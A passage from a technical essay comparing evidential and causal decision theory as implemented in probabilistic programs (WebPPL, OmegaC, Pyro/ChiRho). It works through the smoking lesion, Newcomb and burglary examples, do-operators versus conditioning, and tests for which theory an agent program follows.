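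Since the behaviour is the same on both readings, we could test which one the programmer meant by telling them that a lesion makes people smoke and seeing what they change. A programmer who meant the draw as a belief about the agent should replace it with a self-model, unless they have reason to think this agent is an exception, while one who meant it as CDT should keep it. The restaurant program can't show which they would do, because only what Tom wants influences his choice in the story. Evans and colleagues' note to themselves about evidential and causal decision theory suggests that they hadn't settled the matter.

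The programmer's reasons also matter. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, points out that an evidentialist who may adopt any conditional probabilities can copy every causal recommendation, for example by stipulating that the probability of cancer given smoking equals the probability of cancer given do(smoking). The theories would then no longer differ, so Vassend concludes that there must be limits on how an evidentialist justifies a probability.

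By that standard, an independent draw in the smoking lesion problem needs a justification. An evidential justification is that the agent's code never reads the lesion, since this fact about the agent makes its smoking uninformative about whether it has the lesion. Justifying the draw on the grounds that smoking doesn't cause the lesion is causal reasoning.

### When the agent knows something about the future

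The two readings lead to different behaviour under an exception to the causal Markov condition. Two independent causes can become correlated once we learn about an effect they share. If an agent knows about an effect of its own choice, the choice can therefore be evidence about other causes of that effect, even if the choice has no causes.

Stern, in *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*, gives an example by Nevin Climenhaga. A burglar will pick one of the 1,000 houses in your neighbourhood at random tonight, break down the door if it is still standing, and steal everything. An infallible crystal ball shows your door broken tomorrow morning. You could kick it down yourself, which would hurt a little. Here are the main lines:

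```
var burgled = flip(0.001);
var kick = flip(0.5);
condition(burgled || kick);
```

Suppose a burglary costs 10 and a kick costs 1. If you kick, the probability of a burglary is still 1 in 1,000, so kicking is worth −1.01. If you don't, only the burglar can have broken the door, so refraining is worth −10. An evidential agent that regards its kick as uncaused will therefore kick. But kicking the door doesn't prevent a burglary, so CDT recommends not kicking. The code has the same structure as Evidential Blackmail, and in both problems we get the causal ranking by applying the condition first and setting the action afterwards.

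Stern's other examples include a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Her smoking would be good news, because it would make a more dangerous genetic cause of the low weight less likely, even though smoking can't change the baby's genes.

Stern describes how the problem can arise without crystal balls or oracles. A decision-maker may use a statistical model that has no variable for something they already know. For example, a test may have shown that a smoker's lungs are black, while the model includes the state of the lungs only as a later effect of smoking. The natural way to enter the test result is to condition on that later variable, which can make the choice look like evidence about the smoker's genes. A WebPPL programmer could easily do the same with a borrowed world model.

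Stern's remedy is to update on an intervention that produces the known result, instead of on the result itself. In the door example, we would delete the condition and set the door to broken. The probability of a burglary is then 0.001 whether or not you kick, so kicking is worth −1.01 and refraining −0.01. This restores the causal ranking, but it conflicts with the usual Bayesian rule of conditioning on exactly what one has learned. Stern acknowledges this conflict and that it might be the start of an argument against CDT.

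*Decision and foreknowledge* argues that cases like these pose no new threat to CDT. Even if that is right, Glymour and Meek's argument needs repair, because treating the choice as an intervention and conditioning in the ordinary way doesn't give CDT's answer.

### Uncertainty about the chances

Stern also finds a gap that doesn't require knowledge of the future. The causal Markov condition is plausible for objective chances, but an agent may not know them. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain in New Orleans and an 80% chance of bad air in Shanghai, while another puts both at 40%. You know one of them is right but have no idea which. Neither event affects the other, yet seeing rain in New Orleans should raise your probability of bad air in Shanghai from 60% to 67%, because the rain makes it more likely that the first forecaster is right.

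The same can happen to an agent's own choice. Schwarz, in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, works through an example that we can write in three lines:

```
var h = flip(0.5);
var smoke = flip(h ? 0.9 : 0.1);
var cancer = flip(h ? 0.9 : 0.1);
```

Here `h` represents the agent's uncertainty between two hypotheses about the chances, not a gene or a lesion. Under each hypothesis, smoking and cancer are independent. But if the agent conditions on smoking, the probability of cancer rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If cancer has a utility of −10 and smoking adds 1, the expected utility is −7.2 for smoking and −1.8 for abstaining. The agent would abstain because of a correlation that exists only in its beliefs.

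WebPPL has no way to mark that `h` represents ignorance rather than a cause. A model of a lesion that affects both smoking and cancer would have the same three lines, so the fact that nothing in the code influences the draw doesn't show that nothing in the world influences the act.

`uniformDraw` happens to close this gap. Stern proves that independence survives uncertainty about the chances if every hypothesis gives the act the same probability. Call that probability *c*, and let *wᵢ* be the agent's confidence in hypothesis *i*, which gives the state *s* the probability P*ᵢ*(*s*). Then

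P(*a* | *s*) = Σᵢ *wᵢ* · *c* · P*ᵢ*(*s*) / Σᵢ *wᵢ* · P*ᵢ*(*s*) = *c*

so learning the state says nothing about the act, and learning the act says nothing about the state.

Stern proposes two conditions on genuine choice that would guarantee this. Under Chance Transparency, an agent must be certain of the chance that it will choose each option. Under Chance Indifference, those chances must also be equal, because a choice isn't fully the agent's own if the chances already favour one option. A draw with any fixed probability, such as `flip(0.7)`, meets Chance Transparency, and `uniformDraw` meets both conditions. If the default program is an evidential reasoner, it makes the strongest assumption about choice that Stern considers.

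Chance Indifference also gives Stern a reason for updating on the broken door in an unusual way. Ordinary conditioning on the door raises the probability of a kick from 0.5 to 0.999. With chances that uneven, the agent would no longer have a genuine choice by this standard. Stern doesn't insist that the standard is correct, and says that people who find it naive may have found a new argument against CDT's recommendations.

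A different repair gives up the shared formula. *Interventionist decision theory* (Stern, 2017) develops a variant of David Lewis's causal theory. The agent calculates the expected utility of an intervention under each causal hypothesis and averages the results, weighting each by its confidence in that hypothesis before it considers the act. In Schwarz's example, this keeps the probability of cancer at 0.5 for both options, so the agent smokes.

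Schwarz first thought that this averaging made interventions unnecessary. One could treat "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty" as separate hypotheses, and two-boxing would be better under each. After talking to Stern, Schwarz withdrew the suggestion in *IDT again*. A causal model in which the contents are certain but still depend on the prediction violates another standard axiom, which rules out arrows that make no difference to the probabilities. Schwarz became more doubtful that causal models could provide a decision theory under which an agent never acts on mere correlations.

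### Agents that know their acts have causes

In Schwarz's simplest objection, a robot's internal state fully determines whether it takes one box, and the predictor sometimes errs only because it sees that state imperfectly. Nothing could change the robot's choice independently of its state, so the robot has no intervention to condition on. It still has a decision to make, and many people study decision theory because they want to build such machines.

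Adding some randomness doesn't obviously help. Schwarz imagines that electrical fluctuations in an agent's muscles occasionally make it take one box. These fluctuations are interventions in the technical sense, because they determine the act independently of its usual causes. But the agent doesn't control them, so it would be odd to evaluate one-boxing by asking what to expect if a fluctuation caused it.

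This objection applies rather well to `uniformDraw`, which calls a random number generator. The agent's final action comes from the weighted output of its query, which depends on the utility function, alpha and the world model, all visible in the program. So if the draw expresses the belief that nothing causes the agent's action, that belief is false.

An interventionist can answer that the act only needs to have no causes among the other variables in the model. Tom's utility function causes his choice of restaurant, but it doesn't affect the kitchens, so leaving it out of the model does no harm. We have also seen that an agent that knows all the causes of its act can leave them out and still get the right conditional probabilities. These answers defend the draw as a simplification, but they don't work for Schwarz's robot, which doesn't know its own state and faces a predictor that has partly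 read that state.

Spohn accepts that decisions have causes and effects of their own. An ordinary decision model leaves out the decision itself, which for Spohn is the beliefs, desires and intention that produce the act. Sometimes the decision directly affects things other than the act, as in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if a brain scan shows by midnight that you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours, and you get the money whether or not you drink it. If you make a firm decision before midnight, that decision causes both the payment and the drinking.

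If we remove the decision from the model, the act and the scan are still correlated, and Spohn represents this with a "shadow arrow" from the act to the scan. The arrow reflects the common cause we removed, so it doesn't mean that the act causes the earlier scan. Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way, with an early commitment to one-boxing that causes both the prediction and the act.

In our code, Spohn's reduced model is the agent that uses `copied`, where the action is an independent draw and the forecast is a noisy copy of it. Spohn therefore one-boxes and still claims to be a causal decision theorist. As he admits, the weak point is that the agent must have been committed to one-boxing before it thought about the problem.

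### What the action prior means

If the draw expresses a belief, its probabilities should mean something too. We can test the possible meanings by changing `flip(0.5)` to `flip(0.1)` in `argumentAgent` from the smoking lesion problem. Smoking is still worth −4 and abstaining −5, but the probability that the agent smokes falls from 73% to 23%.

The values of the two actions don't depend on the prior, so the prior can't be an ordinary belief about what the agent will do, or at least not one that gives the agent a reason to act.

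Spohn holds that a decision model should contain no probabilities for the agent's own acts. The agent forms an intention from its beliefs about other things. It may then predict that it will carry out the intention, but that prediction plays no part in forming the intention. Spohn derives premise 2 of the shared argument from this principle. A probabilistic model can represent a cause of an act only if it includes the act's probability given that cause. A model with no probabilities for acts therefore can't represent their causes, whether or not they have causes in the world.

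Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, agrees with Spohn that unconditional probabilities for one's options play no useful role in deliberation. Levi adds that neither of them thinks having such probabilities is contradictory without further assumptions.

The expectation query in `argumentAgent` follows Spohn's principle because it contains a distribution over the lesion for each candidate action but none over the actions themselves. The agent's query does have a prior over actions, and that prior affects the choice in the test. On Spohn's and Levi's view, then, either the prior is not a probability the agent has for its own acts, or it is a mistake in the model.

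The view that deliberation excludes such probabilities has many critics. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) sets out to rebut the main arguments for it. Liu and Price's *Heart of DARCness* (2019) defends a core of the view but attributes some of the dispute to terminology. Vassend shows that the agent's other beliefs limit how far it can do without such probabilities. Someone who thinks they have a 20% chance of passing a test if they study, and a 20% chance if they don't, can't reasonably be 90% confident of passing. Their beliefs must be consistent with some set of probabilities for studying, even if they don't assign it a particular probability.

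Huw Price attributes the act's independence to the standpoint of the person deciding. While they are deciding, the act is up to them, so they treat it as the start of a causal chain and not as evidence of what came before. Stern finds a similar idea in Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that "any possible present volition of ours is (for us) irrelevant to any past event".

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, also argues that causal beliefs by definition constrain the conditional probabilities that EDT uses. EDT and CDT would then be the subjective and objective sides of one theory, and the default program could belong to both. Price still recommends one-boxing in the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem, arguing that causation itself is strange there. This view explains why the draw is independent of the past, but it doesn't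 explain the number in the test, since `flip(0.1)` is as independent as `flip(0.5)`.

The draw might instead be a search device that has no content as a belief. A program has to get its candidate actions from somewhere, and drawing them at random is one way to go through the options. But a search device shouldn't change which option the agent prefers, and `flip(0.1)` does. We can turn the draw into a pure search device by cancelling its probability in the factor:

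```
var prior = Bernoulli({p: 0.1});
var candidate = sample(prior);
// compute eu for the candidate, as before
factor(eu - prior.score(candidate));
```

`score` returns the logarithm of the candidate's prior probability, and subtracting it divides the run's weight by that probability. The agent then smokes 73% of the time for any prior that gives both options nonzero probability. The published agents don't need this correction because their priors are uniform.

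An uneven prior without the correction is best understood as a habit, or as a penalty for departing from one. This reading fits the test, since a habit can change what someone does without changing how good the options are. It also fits Alice's preference for the first bar and Sally's reluctance to press a button twice.

The prior can still function as a belief if the program conditions on an effect of the act. In the burglary example, if the prior probability of a kick is 0.5, the broken door raises the probability of a burglary only to 0.2%. With a prior of 0.01, the broken door raises it to 9%, because you are much less likely to have broken the door yourself. A programmer who chose the prior just to generate candidates would then also have influenced how likely the agent thinks a burglary is.

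### Vassend's argument from doing nothing

Vassend's case against EDT also centers on probabilities for acts, and it doesn't depend on predictors or hidden causes. Suppose your computer works most of the time but occasionally freezes, you know nothing about repairs, and there is no repair shop nearby. You should leave it alone. Vassend thinks we reach this conclusion from the claims that leaving the computer alone won't change how likely it is to work and that tampering with it will make it less likely to work.

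Vassend argues that EDT can't accept both. The overall probability that the computer works is an average of its probabilities given each act, weighted by how likely each act is. So leaving it alone can't give exactly the average if every other act gives less. CDT avoids this problem because it compares each intervention with a separate baseline, which describes the system before anyone intervenes.

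The proof doesn't hold if the agent is certain to leave the computer alone, because then only that act contributes to the average and both claims can be true. The set-up permits this case, since Vassend allows conditional probabilities for acts that have probability zero. But an agent shouldn't have to be certain of its choice to reason its way to it, and `uniformDraw` excludes that certainty anyway.

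A version of Vassend's more formal example shows how this affects a program. A system works when two switches, `u` and `x`, match. Left alone, `x` follows `u` 90% of the time. The agent can force `x` on or off, but can't see `u`.

```
var works = function(act) {
  var u = flip(0.5);
  var x = act === 'leave alone' ? (flip(0.9) ? u : !u)
                                : act === 'force on';
  return x === u;
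};
```

The system works with probability 0.9 if the agent leaves it alone and 0.5 if the agent forces the switch either way. With a uniform draw over the three acts, the overall probability is 0.63, so leaving the system alone appears to raise its chance of working from 0.63 to 0.9. Vassend objects to this result, but leaving the system alone is still the correct choice. If a working system is worth 10, the two-level agent makes that choice 96% of the time at alpha = 1, and each act's evidential value equals its causal value.

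Vassend anticipates this reply and answers that a theory should also capture the reasoning behind the choice. If a computer has malfunctioned about once every three weeks, it seems natural to set the probability of a trouble-free week at 2/3. But an evidentialist can't use 2/3 as the overall probability, which also depends on how likely they are to start tampering.

However, the record comes from weeks in which the owner left the computer alone. An evidentialist can therefore use 2/3 as the probability of a trouble-free week given that they leave it alone, and compare it with the lower probability given that they tamper. This comparison doesn't require an overall probability or exact numbers for the tampering. Vassend is right that it loses the idea of a system undisturbed by anyone's choices. The agent doesn't need that baseline to rank its options, but a WebPPL programmer who wants it can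 write a separate query with no action in it.

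## How can a programmer state the decision theory explicitly?

A programmer can write the causal calculation as an intervention and the evidential one as a condition, using the same world model for both. The two agents then differ in one line, and a reader can see which theory the programmer chose. Church and WebPPL only partly support this, because they have operators for conditioning but none for intervening.

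### Intervening on a program

To intervene on a program, we replace the expression that computes a variable, leave every other line alone, and run the program again. Readers of *Models, simulation, and degrees of belief*, a chapter of Probabilistic Models of Cognition, do this to a program that draws a patient's diseases and then the symptoms. They replace `var lungCancer = flip(0.01)` with `var lungCancer = true`. The chapter describes this as simulating "only patients known to have that disease", which would be filtering, but the reader has edited the program. The difference doesn't matter here because nothing in the program causes lung cancer, so filtering and editing give the same distribution of symptoms.

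Conditioning and intervening give different results for a variable that has causes. In the chapter's simplest version, a patient has a cold with probability 0.2 and coughs if they have a cold or lung cancer. Among the runs with a cough, 4.8% include lung cancer. If we intervene by replacing the line that computes the cough with `true`, the figure stays at the base rate of 1%, because making a patient cough doesn't affect whether they have cancer.

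Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* defines an intervention as a procedure that takes a program's code and returns new code that holds the chosen variables at fixed values throughout the computation. Conditioning instead leaves the code unchanged and keeps only the runs with a particular outcome.

A condition can also test things that an intervention can't set. In the formal language of *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (2018), an intervention is a finite list of variables with a value for each. "The forecast matches the action" is a relation between two variables, so it can't go on the list, but `condition` accepts it. To turn it into an intervention, the programmer has to decide which variable follows the other, because the matching constraint doesn't specify a causal direction.

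Programs also differ from the systems of equations that usually represent causes, because a program's variables can change while it runs. In one of Icard's examples, Bea and Cam each check whether the other is already helping Alf, and go to help if not. If we intervene to put Alf in trouble, both go. If we also intervene to put Bea at the scene, Cam stays home, even though Bea would have gone anyway. In a system of equations, fixing a variable at the value it would have taken changes nothing. WebPPL mostly avoids this, since it allows reassignment only through a special global store.

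### Why WebPPL programmers pass arguments

WebPPL's *Language Overview* lists the language's whole syntax, which includes no operator for intervening. WebPPL does have `condition`, `observe` and `factor` for incorporating evidence. The first two use `factor` internally, so all three reweight runs of the program. Goodman and colleagues introduce Church's building blocks as function definitions, random primitives such as `flip`, the conditional `if`, and `mem`, none of which is an operator for intervening.

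Programmers therefore make the action an argument of the world model. Setting that argument is an intervention on a variable that the function's author chose in advance. *Bayesian causal inference via probabilistic program synthesis* (2019) contrasts this design with its own, which treats an experiment as an edit to the code and so keeps the causal model separate from the interventions on it. When the action is an argument, the code doesn't show what the argument replaced. For example, the `argumentAgent` program has no line that models why people smoke, so we can't tell whether its author removed such a line deliberately or never thought about it.

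Tavares, Koppel and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* that the missing operator, `do`, can't be added as a macro (a shorthand that expands into existing code) in the core of their language, OmegaC. They compare two functions that behave identically in every program without `do`. One computes a value when called, while the other computes it beforehand and stores it. An intervention on something the value depends on affects the first function but not the second, so `do` distinguishes two functions that no macro could, since a macro would expand into code without `do`. The theorem doesn't cover WebPPL, but a similar obstacle exists there. After `var lesion = flip(0.5)` runs, `lesion` holds true or false, not the expression that an intervention would replace.

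### The same choice with do and with condition

OmegaC gets around this by storing each variable's definition and computing its value only when needed. The expression `y | do(x -> v)` gives the value `y` would have had if the program had defined `x` as `v`. If `x` is 0 and `y` is `x + 1`, then `y` is 1 and `y | do(x -> -1)` is 0. The smoking lesion problem looks roughly like this:

```
lesion = ~ bern(0.5),
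urge   = ~ unif(0, 1),
smoke  = urge < (if lesion then 0.8 else 0.2),
u      = (if lesion then -10 else 0) + (if smoke then 1 else 0)

u | (smoke == a)       -- evidential
u | do(smoke -> a)     -- causal
```

The average of `u` is −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining under the first rule, and −4 and −5 under the second. An agent can then weight each action by the exponential of its average, as before. Both versions keep the self-model, so a reader can see that the causal programmer knew how the lesion affects smoking and chose to cut that link.

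When the agent also has evidence, the order of the two operators matters, as the order of the steps did in Evidential Blackmail. Let `request` be the test that exactly one of `scandal` and `pay` is true, and let `u` be the agent's money:

```
(u | do(pay -> a)) | request
(u | request) | do(pay -> a)
```

The first line intervenes only on the outcome and gives the causal values. The second also intervenes on the `pay` inside `request` and gives the evidential values, so a program can contain `do` and still follow EDT. Tavares and colleagues recommend the order in the first line for counterfactual questions, where we want to change the past action but keep what we observed.

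OmegaC can also express more complex interventions, such as one that fails with some probability. This can model an agent that chooses not to smoke but sometimes smokes anyway.

Pyro, a probabilistic programming language built on Python, has its own `do` operator. ChiRho, a library from the research group Basis, extends it to more complex causal questions. ChiRho lets a programmer write a model with no causal operators and add interventions later. The main example in Basis' *Causal probabilistic programming without tears* happens to use our smoking rates. Half of people are stressed, and they smoke with probability 0.8, compared with 0.2 for everyone else. Stress raises the risk of cancer a great deal and smoking raises it by 0.05. Here are the two ways to set up the model for a candidate action:

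```
causal     = do(causal_model, {"smokes": candidate})
evidential = condition(causal_model, {"smokes": candidate})
```

Under `condition`, the probability of cancer is 0.71 for smokers and 0.24 for non-smokers. Under `do`, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.45. If cancer lowers utility by 10 and smoking raises it by 1, the evidential values are −6.1 for smoking and −2.4 for abstaining, and the causal values are −4 and −4.5. At alpha = 1, the causal agent smokes 62% of the time and the evidential agent 2%. The second line also needs an inference step to weight the runs. Without that step, the program fixes `smokes` but leaves stress at even odds, so its output looks causal.

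Pyro's `do` sets the value that later lines use but, unusually, also draws the value the variable would have had without the intervention. The forum thread *Posterior Predictive of Interventional Distributions (do operator)* explains that a program can condition on this second value. We could use this to model an agent with the lesion problem's self-model that notices it was about to smoke, treats that inclination as evidence, and treats its act as an intervention. The probability of a lesion is then 0.8 whatever the agent does, so smoking is worth −7 and abstaining −8.

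Other systems also combine evidence with intervention. *MultiVerse* (2019) presents an engine that uses weighted samples to update on the evidence, intervene, and then predict. In *Typed Abstractions for Causal Probabilistic Programming*, Wang, Stein and colleagues rebuild ChiRho's core in Haskell. Their example is a car that has fuel with probability 0.8 and a working battery with probability 0.9, and that failed to start. To calculate the probability that it would have started with fuel, they make two copies of the model that share the battery, set the fuel in one copy, and condition on the failure in the other. The result is 9/14, or about 64%. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) uses the same two-copy construction in a proof for a logic programming language.

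Wang and colleagues also allow interventions only at points the programmer has declared. In an agent program, the declaration would show which variable the programmer regards as the agent's choice.

### Computing an intervention from conditions

A language without `do` can sometimes compute its result from ordinary probabilities, with no intervention. Jacobs and colleagues show how in a calculus of diagrams, where conditioning compares two wires and rescales what remains, and intervening cuts the wire that leads into the action. In their example, a gene influences both smoking and cancer, and smoking causes cancer only through tar. Nobody can observe the gene. They cut the wire into smoking and rearrange the diagram until the gene disappears. In symbols, with *s* for smoking, *t* for tar and *c* for cancer, the result is

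P(*c* | do(*s*)) = Σₜ P(*t* | *s*) · Σₛ′ P(*s*′) · P(*c* | *s*′, *t*)

With their data, this gives a 54% chance of cancer for someone made to smoke and 25% for someone made to abstain. The right-hand side contains only marginal and conditional probabilities, so a WebPPL programmer could compute the causal value with `Infer`, `condition` and some arithmetic. Finding `condition` in an agent's code is therefore weak evidence that the agent uses evidential decision theory.

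The formula is correct only if the assumed diagram is correct. If the gene also affected tar, or smoking harmed people in some other way, the same code would give a wrong answer without any warning. The method also needs every combination of smoking and tar to have positive probability. If all smokers and no nonsmokers had tar, nobody could separate the effects of smoking and tar.

### How to test an existing agent program

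Most agent programs don't use these operators, so we have to work out the theory from the code. The first step is to list everything correlated with the action, including its causes and effects, anything that shares a cause with it, anything that a condition links to it, and any copy of the agent's code. Probabilistic Models of Cognition traces dependence by finding which expressions the program has to evaluate to get a value. Icard notes that two variables that use the same random bits can be correlated even if neither affects the other, so this method can miss a correlation. Icard also proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether one variable directly affects another. It is therefore worth running the world model without its utility factor and comparing how often each variable's values occur with each action.

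The programmer next finds the query in which the program draws each item. An agent already knows anything drawn outside its query and passed in, such as the lesion in the informed version of `selfModelAgent`. The utility factor can change the probability of anything drawn inside the agent's query, but not of anything drawn inside the expectation query. Some boundaries between queries make no difference. In the game where Alice and Bob choose bars, no query receives a variable from the one around it, and Jacobs and colleagues merge all the nested queries into one. At depth *n*, Bob then chooses each bar with probability proportional to its popularity raised to the power 2*n* + 1.

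The programmer can then check how the candidate action enters the world model. If it is passed in as an input, it replaces the line that would have generated the action. If the program generates an action and keeps only the runs where it matches the candidate, the action counts as evidence. A quick test is to run the expectation query with WebPPL's `forward` method, which ignores factors and conditions, and see whether the values change. For `selfModelAgent`, they change from −7 and −2 to −4 and −5. But a change shows only that the query contains some evidence, which might be an ordinary observation, such as the door the host opens in the Monty Hall problem, rather than the action.

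Finally, we can vary the strength of each non-causal correlation, keeping the payoffs and marginal probabilities fixed, and check whether the agent's choice changes. In the lesion problem, we can raise the smoking rate among people with the lesion and lower it by the same amount among people without it, so that half of people still smoke and half still have the lesion. The table gives the probability that each agent smokes at alpha = 1.

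| Smoking rate with and without the lesion | `argumentAgent` | `selfModelAgent` | `oneLevelAgent` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 73.1% | 50.0% | 69.0% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 64.4% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 73.1% | 0.7% | 40.5% |

The first agent ignores the correlation, as a causal agent should, and the second responds to it strongly. The marginal probabilities have to stay fixed because they may affect a causal agent's choice. If only healthy people enjoyed smoking, for example, a more common lesion would make smoking less attractive under CDT as well.

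The test needs a hidden state that the agent is uncertain about. An evidential agent that knows whether it has the lesion won't change its choice, so the test can't distinguish it from a causal agent.

### When the test misleads

The test also fails if the programmer codes the correlation as a causal arrow. With the `copied` predictor, raising the accuracy from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the probability of one-boxing from 27% to 99.9%. Both an evidential agent and a causal agent that believed its choice caused the forecast would respond this way.

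We can tell the two kinds of agent apart by rewriting the world model so that the forecast determines the action. An agent that conditions on the action matching the candidate still favours one box after this change, while an agent that passes the candidate as an argument switches to two boxes, as in the earlier listings for Newcomb's problem.

One-level agents cause a different problem, because changing a correlation can change how risky an action looks. Suppose a hidden trait gives a person an equal chance of gaining or losing 5, while everyone else gets 0. Half of people have the trait, and it makes them more likely to gamble, but gambling has no effect on utility. The expected utility of every action is 0 however strong the correlation is, so EDT and CDT are both indifferent. If people with the trait gamble at a rate of 0.8 and others at 0.2, a one-level agent that draws its action from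 these rates gambles 79% of the time at alpha = 1. It would gamble half the time if both rates were 0.5, and the difference arises only because the agent is risk-seeking.

Repeating the test at a low alpha helps if we correct for the weaker weighting by dividing the log odds between the actions by alpha. With an even action prior, the result approaches the difference in evidential expected utility as alpha shrinks. For the gambler, it falls from 1.3 at alpha = 1 to 0.7 at 0.1 and 0.07 at 0.01, so the effect was almost entirely a taste for risk. For the one-level agent with the lesion, it is about −4.7 at alpha = 0.1, close to the evidential difference of −5.

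### What the operators leave to the programmer

The effects of an intervention follow whatever dependencies the code contains, so the forecast changes with the action in a model that uses `copied`. The action also counts as a direct cause of the forecast under Icard's test, because changing the action while holding everything else fixed changes the forecast. Icard accepts that this definition blurs the distinction between causal and other kinds of dependence. In a program about students and pencils, for example, the number of students determines whether a fifth student exists, which isn't causation in the ordinary sense.

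artint.info's *Probabilistic Causal Models*, part of an AI textbook, gives a standard for judging an arrow. A line describes a causal mechanism if its result has the same probability whether someone sets its inputs or merely observes them. By that standard, the line `noisyCopy(candidate)` is causal only if making someone take one box would give a 90% chance of a one-boxing forecast. The program can't tell us whether it would, because that is a fact about the predictor.

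Operators alone also don't determine the decision theory when the world model contains the agent's own code, because the programmer still has to choose what to intervene on. In OmegaC, a programmer can intervene on a function as well as a value. Suppose a function `decide` produces both the agent's action and the simulated action that the predictor reads. Setting only the agent's action gives CDT's answer, while replacing `decide` also changes the prediction and gives functional decision theory's answer. OmegaC can only replace something that has a name and is in scope, and a simulated choice inside another function might not meet those conditions.

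An evidential agent's choice can depend on a default of the language. In OmegaC, two variables with the same random definition share one draw unless the programmer marks them as independent with `~`. In WebPPL, every call to `sample` makes a new draw. Suppose `decide` is noisy and the predictor runs it again. In OmegaC without `~`, the agent's action determines what the simulation did, so an agent that conditions on its action would favour one box. In WebPPL, the action gives no information about the simulation, so the agent would favour two boxes.

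Basis states that interventions of this kind rely on an assumption economists and statisticians call autonomy, which is that an intervention should change a few parts of a model and leave the rest as they were. The assumption is reasonable for smoking and stress, since making someone smoke doesn't alter how stress works. It is much less clear for an agent and an exact simulation of it. If the code is deterministic, setting the agent's action while leaving the simulation alone describes a world in which the same code produces two different outputs from the same input.
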